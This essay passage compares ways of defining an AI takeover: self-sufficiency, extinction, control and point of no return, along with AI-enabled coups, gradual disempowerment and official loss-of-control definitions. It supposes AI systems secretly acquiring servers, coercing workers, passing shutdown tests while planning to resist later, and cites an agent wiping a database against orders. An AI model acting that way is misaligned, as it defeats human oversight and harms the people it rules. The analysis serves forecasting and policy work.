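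Jedlička is right that a decline without serious opposition would be strange, given how people have reacted to past upheavals. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, but their arguments show how it could fail, not that it would. The timing of resistance probably matters most. A general strike loses much of its power once factories and tax offices no longer need people. Conflict might also make it easier to date the loss of control. If millions of people tried and failed to reverse automation, that would be much clearer evidence than a slow change in who drafts the laws.

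### When a small group takes over with AI

A 2025 report from the research organisation Forethought, *AI-enabled coups*, considers how a few people could use AI to seize a country. Plotters normally need soldiers to follow their orders and officials to keep the government running, and any of these people can refuse. If AI systems could do their jobs, the plotters would need far fewer human allies.

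The report describes three dangers. A head of state could order the military to use AI systems that are loyal to him rather than to the law. Someone who helps build the systems could give them a secret loyalty, so that they seem to serve the public until they receive a signal. Or a few people at an AI company or in a government could have sole use of systems that are much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

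Such a coup could leave most people as powerless as an AI takeover would. Most definitions of AI takeover exclude it because humans, however few, are still in charge. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists human takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a separate problem. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also distinguishes a state that uses AI to dominate its rivals from AI that escapes human control. It warns that such a state could use AI surveillance to make a totalitarian regime unshakable.

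Distinguishing an AI takeover from a coup of this kind matters in practice because training AI systems to obey the person in charge could make a takeover less likely but a coup easier. A takeover happens because AI systems don't do what people want, whereas the coup works because they obey a few people.

It can still be hard to tell a human coup that uses AI from an AI takeover. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that plotters would have to trust AI systems to seize power for them, and could not easily use other people to keep those systems in check. Misaligned systems would then have an excellent chance to keep the power for themselves. If they did hand it over, the commenter adds, that would be some evidence that they were aligned. But a dictator who learned everything about the country from AI reports, and gave every order through AI, might believe for years that the coup had succeeded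 even though the systems had kept control.

### Handing over power willingly

People might also want AI systems to govern. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. Whether such a handover counts as a takeover depends on whether people validly granted the AI systems that power. Similarly, in Bales's example, a basketball coach doesn't disempower players who have agreed to be coached.

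It is hard to say what would make such a grant valid. Suppose 60% of voters in every country agreed to let AI systems govern permanently. The other 40% didn't agree, and neither did anyone born later. Those who agreed might have felt they had no real choice, because countries that kept human governments were falling behind. Or AI systems might have spent ten years influencing what voters believed. Bales mentions that AI systems could steer civilisation indirectly by shaping people's beliefs and preferences. He doesn't count this as disenfranchisement, but he thinks it raises similar issues.

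A grant of power can also be valid at first and stop being valid later. If voters gave AI systems power for 20 years and the systems refused to give it up when the term ended, the takeover would begin that day, even if nothing changed in how the country was run.

Fair trades raise the same problem gradually. AI systems might buy one farm or company after another at prices the owners were happy with. Even if each sale was fair, after enough sales people who had never sold anything could have no say in what happened to most of the world's land. Greenblatt's definition excludes such deals, but someone who cares mainly about humanity's influence over the future might want to include them.

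### A weapon that leaves nobody in power

The fifth row is a disaster in which no AI gains anything. A terrorist uses an AI system to design a disease, releases it, and everyone dies. The power stations then stop, which shuts down the AI systems too. Hendrycks and colleagues would class this under terrorism rather than loss of control, since the AI did what a person asked.

The extinction criterion probably includes a case in which a terrorist uses an AI to cause human extinction, but that depends on how much the AI contributed. Most people would say the AI helped cause the deaths if it invented a disease that no human could have designed, but not if it only corrected the spelling in the terrorist's notes.

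Bales observes that extinction would plausibly end humanity's influence over civilisation, since "nonexistence typically precludes influence". But humans can lose power without AI systems gaining it, and in this case nobody has it. The case would be harder to classify if the AI population had been self-sufficient, because obedient machines might then keep carrying out dead people's orders. At first they would arguably be following human decisions, but eventually they would face a situation the orders didn't cover and have to decide for themselves.

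### Humanity as digital minds

Suppose everyone's body has died, but computers run a working copy of each person's mind. Whether this counts as extinction depends on the definition. For Greenblatt, it depends mostly on whether people consented. The other two criteria are just as uncertain.

If digital people count as humans, the test for self-sufficiency has to remove them along with all other humans. The remaining systems might then fail, for instance if digital people were operating the robots that repair the power stations. If digital people count as AI systems, they stay, and the AI population could be self-sufficient even if minds that began as human do all the essential work.

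Kulveit and colleagues mention a future of this kind that the economist Robin Hanson described in 2016. In it, digital people, most of them short-lived copies of a few very productive individuals, work so fast that ordinary humans can't compete. If these digital people came to rule everyone else, Greenblatt's definition of AI takeover would exclude the outcome because digital post-humans rather than AIs would hold the power, though to ordinary humans it might seem much like being ruled by AI.

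Control also depends on who runs the computers. Whoever runs them could pause a digital person, copy them or change what they want. Eight billion digital people could hold elections and pass laws, but if AI systems ran those computers and could change what the voters wanted, it would be hard to say that humans were in charge.

### A rogue deployment inside one company

AI systems that secretly controlled a leading AI company would still depend on its suppliers and would not govern anyone outside it, so the answer to all three questions is "no".

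The last answer could change if armies came to depend on the company's models, as they do in Cotra's path to takeover, even if the company grew no bigger. The answer depends less on how many companies the systems control than on who relies on those companies and whether they could manage without them.

The answer under the self-sufficiency definition would take longer to change, because controlling an AI company doesn't give AI systems mines or power stations. Cotra suggests on Planned Obsolescence that they could get some of what they lack by manipulating or coercing people into building it, perhaps in secret.

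### Where the two narrower criteria go wrong

The control criterion is closest to what people ordinarily mean by "takeover", so we can use it to check the other two. The extinction criterion excludes every takeover that humanity survives, and it includes some disasters in which no AI gains power. The self-sufficiency criterion excludes AI rule that depends on human labour, and it includes self-sufficient automation that remains under human control.

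The self-sufficiency criterion may exclude some takeovers only temporarily. AI systems that ruled the world but still depended on human workers would have the time and authority to replace them, and the criterion would then apply. But the extinction criterion might never apply if the AI systems had no reason to kill the people they ruled.

### Adding "and not under human control"

An obvious way to repair the self-sufficiency criterion is to also require that humans don't control the AI population. If powerful AI systems don't care about people, people may still be safe because the systems need them or because people can make the systems obey. The combined criterion describes a world in which neither is true.

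The added condition rightly excludes a fully automated economy that obeys humans. It also excludes a coup in which the plotters keep control of their machines. The definition still excludes the case where AI systems rule but depend on human workers, because adding a condition can only remove cases.

The combined criterion also includes some cases that aren't takeovers. Suppose a company sends self-copying machines to mine the asteroids, and the machines stop responding to messages. They can carry on without us and nobody controls them, but they have no power over anyone on Earth. A population of AI systems that people had validly chosen as their government could also meet the criterion.

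A bigger difficulty is that "human control" brings back most of the ambiguity that the self-sufficiency criterion avoided. Suppose people could switch off every AI system, but doing so would kill a billion people because the same systems run the power grid and hospitals. Hardly any government would dare to do it. Or suppose people could close any factory but couldn't choose what the others build. It is unclear whether people have control in either case. The phrase also doesn't specify which humans must have control, so a world where one dictator commands all the machines would count as being under human control.

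The criterion also has to specify which AI systems it covers. If 99% of them obey people and 1% don't, the whole population might be self-sufficient even though the disobedient 1% could not last a month without parts from the rest. Combining the self-sufficiency of the whole with the disobedience of a small part would be misleading, so the same group of systems should have to be both self-sufficient and disobedient. But this requirement excludes a case in which the disobedient 1% controls the world's weapons and forces the others to supply it.

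These choices affect when the criterion starts to apply. Suppose machines take over the last essential human job in 2045, and people overrule an AI system for the last time in 2048, then try again in 2055 and fail. The AI population is self-sufficient from 2045. People may have lost control at any point between 2048 and 2055, and nobody would have known until 2055, because nobody had tried to overrule a system in between.

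Regular tests would narrow the gap. Each year, governments could order a few randomly chosen data centres to shut down and check that they did. A refusal would show that people had lost control of at least those systems. Compliance would show much less, since AI systems that planned to resist only when it mattered could tolerate losing a few data centres a year.

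## Which definition serves which purpose?

A yearly shutdown test would suit a government that wants to know whether it still controls its data centres. It would be much less useful to a forecaster predicting when dangerous AI will arrive, or to a campaigner who has one sentence to explain the danger. The table gives rough judgements of four possible tests on five properties that matter to such people. The last test, the *point of no return*, is the moment when people lose the ability to prevent a bad outcome, which may come years before the outcome.

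| | Self-sufficiency | Extinction | Control | Point of no return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would two observers agree on the verdict? | Mostly, except while a few humans still do jobs that machines might manage | Yes, apart from odd cases such as digital minds | Often not | Rarely, even afterwards |
| Can people see it coming? | Yes, by tracking which jobs still need humans | Only by watching for something else that comes earlier | Partly, by testing whether AI systems obey | Hardly |
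| Does it arrive in time to act? | Possibly, but late | No | Only if the loss is partial or reversible | No, people have to act before it |
| How much of the feared harm does it cover? | None directly, though it makes the worst harm easier | Everyone's death, but nothing that people survive | Loss of power, whether or not anyone dies | Any disaster that people can no longer prevent |
| Does the public understand it? | Easy to picture, but easy to mistake for a prediction that everyone will die | Very easily | The word is familiar, but people mean different things by it | The phrase is familiar, but hard to apply |

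A definition that is easy to apply may leave out much of what people fear. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, searched 130 works for scenarios in which humans lose control of AI. They found 40, but only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. Four of those 12 ended in human extinction, though the researchers note that extinction may be over-represented because it is clear-cut. They left out human disempowerment because it was too uncertain. Economic damage would also be a poor measure of disempowerment, since AI rulers who took all power but made people richer might cause none.

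### A target for forecasters

People had argued over what counts as artificial general intelligence, and Cotra wanted a milestone they could forecast without arguing about words. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". In the weeks before Cotra's post, the commentator Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 basically met this definition. Cotra disagreed on Planned Obsolescence, partly because the model couldn't yet run a profitable vending machine, but she didn't find the argument very interesting. She thinks phrases such as "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" make people lose interest, and that people interpret them very differently. She prefers to describe in detail the consequences that made the capability worth forecasting, because most people can picture robots mining quartz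 and building power stations after every human has died.

Asking when AI systems could take over would be closer to what she worries about, but two forecasters might say 2028 and 2045 only because they meant different things by "take over". Self-sufficiency is a compromise because it is easier to define but still closely connected to the danger of extinction.

The milestone also suggests what to look for in the near future. Cotra wrote in January 2026 that if the next version of Claude tried to take over the world that summer, it would be trying to become more self-sufficient, and people could watch for signs of this. For example, a model might secretly rent servers or persuade somebody to build it a robot factory. Either would be a step towards self-sufficiency, though not enough to achieve it.

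Her last reason is that the milestone brings out disagreements that vaguer terms hide. She expected many people who say we already have artificial general intelligence to find her ten-year forecast absolutely crazy. Cotra and Lee's conversation suggests she was right. They discovered a gap of about 40 years between their median dates and traced much of it to different views on robot hands, repair costs and unwritten know-how, which other people can study. Two people who gave different answers to a survey question that combined extinction with disempowerment would learn much less about why they disagreed.

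But asking about self-sufficiency mostly brings out disagreements about robots and factories. Two people might both expect self-sufficient AI in 2040 but put the chance of a takeover at 1% and 60%, because only the first expects the machines to obey. A third person might share Lee's 50-year median and still fear that AI will seize power in 2029 and rule by relying on human workers. Their answers about self-sufficiency would not show which of them was worried about takeover.

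Cotra's own reservations, that self-sufficiency would come late and that AI systems might rule before they reach it, support the same conclusion. The date of self-sufficiency is useful as a rough estimate of the earliest that AI systems would deliberately kill everyone, assuming they want to survive. It is much less useful for predicting when a takeover might happen, which could be before or after that date.

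### Counting the people AI still needs

For policy, Cotra expects weaker versions of the self-sufficiency milestone to matter more, such as a count of the humans that AI systems can't do without. AI systems become self-sufficient only when that count reaches zero, but the count could provide warnings for years before then.

Suppose that AI systems need 30 million people today, which fits Cotra's guess of tens of millions, and that the number halves every year. It would fall to 1,000 after

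$$\log_2 \frac{30{,}000{,}000}{1{,}000} \approx 15 \text{ years},$$

and to one person after about 25. A government that acted when the count reached 1,000 would have ten more years than one that waited for the last worker. The halving time is invented, but for any steady rate of decline, the count would spend a large part of its fall at levels that look tiny next to where it started.

The number of workers AI systems need matters because, as Cotra points out, systems that needed only a few thousand people could manage with coerced workers or willing helpers. A thousand workers could live in one guarded compound, where the AI systems could watch each of them all day. If the systems needed 10 million workers, they would have to control about as many people as live in Portugal. They could hardly do this in secret, and if just 1% of the workers rebelled, the AI systems would face 100,000 people.

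AI systems would also find it much easier to recruit a thousand volunteers than ten million, since ten million is one in every 800 people on Earth and a thousand is one in 8 million. Some people might help for money, or because they thought AI ought to be in charge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions that people who become emotionally attached to AI systems may want to free them from restrictions for ethical reasons, though nobody knows how common such motives are. It cites an OpenAI finding that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of heightened attachment. With 700 million weekly users, that is about a million people. Almost none of them would help AI systems seize power, but if one in a thousand did, there would be a thousand volunteers.

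They would be useful only if the remaining jobs were fairly simple, or if the AI could tell them what to do, so a warning system would also have to record the skills those jobs require.

Lee doubts that a thousand people could ever be enough. If he is right, the count might stay in the millions for decades and then suddenly fall to zero. In that case, an alarm set at 10,000 people would give very little warning, so governments would need to set it much higher or watch how fast the number was falling.

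The count would also fall if companies replaced workers with machines that always obeyed. So a low count would show that people had lost one of their protections in case AI systems stopped obeying, but not that the systems were taking over. A government would still need another way to check whether the systems were obeying.

### The case for talking about extinction

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, and the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*).

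Getting all these people to sign a sentence about disempowerment would probably have been harder. Most readers know what extinction is and don't need to be told why it would be bad. Somebody would have had to explain who loses what kind of power, and Barnett would have replied that some forms of disempowerment are fine.

Because "extinction" is such a powerful word, people use it for things it doesn't cover. Amadori and colleagues describe an "extinction doctrine", the view that humanity will probably lose control of superintelligent AI, with terrible results. The doctrine includes futures in which people survive, such as the collapse of civilisation or permanent subjugation. They defend the name by arguing that extinction is the outcome its supporters predict most often, and that the others are about as grave and irrevocable. The name is reasonable for a school of thought, but a reader who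 hears that an expert holds the extinction doctrine can't tell whether that expert thinks everyone will die.

Extinction also makes a poor forecasting question, because nobody can ever confirm that it happened. If one forecaster gives it a 1% chance within ten years and another gives it 30%, the first will look better to anyone still alive to check. A track record built on such questions will therefore favour whoever gives the lowest numbers, even if higher ones were more reasonable. Forecasts of self-sufficiency don't have this problem, since Cotra and Lee could both be around in 2036 to see whose prediction was closer.

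Finally, anyone who warns of extinction invites the reply that killing everyone is very hard. RAND's study supports this reply, at least for the methods it considered. A campaigner then has to explain how AI would reach isolated islands and research stations. Listeners who aren't convinced may wrongly decide there is nothing to worry about, even though AI systems could take over without killing anyone. So "extinction" works well in a short public statement by people who believe it could happen, but it is risky to base the whole case for preventing a takeover on it.

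### How the definition moves the deadline

People may also think they have much more time if they count the years until extinction rather than until a loss of control. In an X post that Amadori and colleagues quoted in September 2025, the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple wrote that the time until human extinction remained "long", at 10 to 20 years, but that an irrecoverable loss of control now seemed only 1 to 5 years away.

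His estimates, counted from September 2025, place the loss of control between 2026 and 2030 and extinction between 2035 and 2045. He expected the loss of control to come through economic competition or "psychological parasitism", which presumably means AI systems that spread by exploiting their users' minds.

Suppose governments had started work that month on a treaty to limit dangerous AI and needed eight years to negotiate it and train inspectors. They would finish in 2033, before Dalrymple's entire range for extinction but after his entire range for losing control. Someone who had heard only the extinction figure would think the treaty was in time, but on Dalrymple's view it would be at least three years too late.

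These are one person's guesses, from a social media post that included no calculation. The order of events is more believable than the dates. Extinction caused by a permanent loss of control has to come after that loss, and AI systems might spend the years in between replacing the workers they still need. Cotra's date for even odds of self-sufficiency, around 2036, falls near the start of Dalrymple's range for extinction. This fits her argument that self-sufficiency comes first, but agreement between two people's guesses is very weak evidence.

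### What official texts say instead

Official documents tend to define loss of control rather than use self-sufficiency or extinction as their test. Their definitions differ on how bad the loss of control has to be.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control", where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". It mentions extinction only as an outcome that some experts find plausible. This probably helps a report whose contributors disagree, because someone who thinks AI will never kill everyone can still accept the definition and discuss how to prevent loss of control.

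The January 2025 edition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues pointed out that this left unclear whether cases where recovery was very difficult but possible would count. The new wording includes such cases. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, keeps the older phrase.

The distinction between "extremely costly" and "impossible" matters most to people who plan for emergencies. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole framework on it. If shutting down a rogue system means cutting power to hospitals for a week, a government faces a terrible decision but can still choose to do it. If no method of shutting the system down would work, preparing for a shutdown is useless. Even then, humanity might survive indefinitely in a marginal position rather than go extinct.

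The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that companies can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act, sets a lower threshold. It describes loss of control as the danger that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" an AI model, and doesn't require the loss to be permanent.

Stix and colleagues argue that, on this wording, people may already be losing control. They cite a coding system that wiped a production database although its user had told it not to change anything. The user couldn't reliably direct it, but regaining control was easy, so the Safety Report's definition would not cover the case.

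This reading makes the code sound broader than it is. The code treats loss of control as one of four "systemic risks", and a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely. One lost database would hardly qualify. The same fault might qualify if it wiped databases at thousands of companies in a day, even if engineers restored everything within a week. The European Commission lists difficulty of reversal as a factor that can contribute to a systemic risk, not as a requirement. So the main difference is that the code covers large failures that people can recover from, while the Safety Report doesn't.

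A developer can set its threshold earlier still. As an example of company policy, Stix and colleagues cite Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework, which concerns capabilities that could help AI systems "undermine human control". A developer can test for such capabilities before it releases a model, so this threshold is a useful early check. It is a poor definition of takeover, though, because a model could have these capabilities and never misuse them.

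None of these texts defines takeover. Chin and colleagues argue that enough disruption can make people lose control without AI gaining it. For example, faulty trading and power-management systems might bring down banks and electricity grids together, leaving nobody in charge of the economy. The Safety Report's definition would not cover plotters who ruled the world through obedient AI. Billions of people would have lost their power, but the AI would not be "outside of anyone's control" because the plotters would still control it.

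Gradual disempowerment is the hardest case for these texts. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems get around human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people hand over important decisions because they trust the systems or fear falling behind competitors, until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to intervene effectively. The Safety Report's chapter on loss of control covers only the active kind and leaves similar passive scenarios partly to a chapter on human autonomy. A government that took its warning signs from the loss-of-control chapter would look for AI systems that deceive people or resist shutdown, and might miss a decline in which every system follows instructions.

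### The point of no return

All these definitions describe what has happened to people or machines. Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, argues that anyone who wants to prevent a takeover should care instead about the day when people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. He was thinking partly of career plans. Someone who expects a takeover in 12 years might spend ten years training to prevent it, then find that the last real chance had come after six.

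Kokotajlo gives three examples of how it could become too late before AI systems control anything:

- A company has a superhuman AI system locked in its lab, but nobody knows how to align it. Other developers will soon build and release their own, and there isn't time to convince them of the danger.
- Many weaker AI systems are spread throughout the economy. They improve much faster than safety research does, and they make so much money that any attempt to slow down meets overwhelming political opposition.
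- AI is good at persuasion but not much else. Its use has made politics so tribal that governments and AI projects can no longer take the risk seriously.

In all three, humans still govern every country, and the self-sufficiency, extinction and control criteria would not apply, although a takeover might by then be very hard to stop. The main strength of the point-of-no-return idea is that it covers such cases, since any effort to prevent a takeover has to succeed before that point. Kokotajlo quotes Toby Ord, who makes the same argument about existential risk in general, that we should focus on the "time of action" rather than on when the disaster occurs.

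But people would find it very hard to tell when they had passed the point, because they would have to know what would have happened if they had tried something else. In the second example, one campaigner might think the opposition was too strong to overcome, while another thought a single bad accident would change voters' minds. They could agree on every fact about the present and still disagree about whether it was too late, and if nobody tried, they might never find out who was right.

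Whether it is too late to prevent a takeover also depends on who is trying to prevent it. Safety researchers might have lost all their influence while a president could still order every large data centre to close. It would then be too late for the researchers acting alone, but not for the president or for researchers who could speak to the president.

Passing the point of no return also doesn't mean that a takeover will follow. Suppose the chance of a takeover is 30% and nobody can change it any more. By Kokotajlo's definition, the point of no return has passed, but anyone who defined takeover as passing that point would wrongly count a takeover 70% of the time.

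Kokotajlo allows that people might lose their influence gradually, over several years, and that the process may already have begun. This is a bigger problem for the idea than he suggests, because a gradual loss has no natural date. Suppose that an all-out effort today could remove 60% of the risk, and that this share shrinks by a fifth every year. After $t$ years, the effort could remove

$$0.6 \times 0.8^{t}$$

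of the risk. If a "significant" reduction means at least 30%, the point of no return comes after about three years. If it means at least 10%, it comes after eight. The two dates describe the same world, and the five years between them come entirely from the choice of threshold.

In this example, the effort could remove 60% of the risk if it started now and 48% if it started a year later. That loss is the same whichever threshold people choose for "too late". Someone deciding whether to start a safety project therefore needs an estimate of how much less it would achieve if they started it next year, and can make the decision without agreeing with anyone else on when it will be too late.
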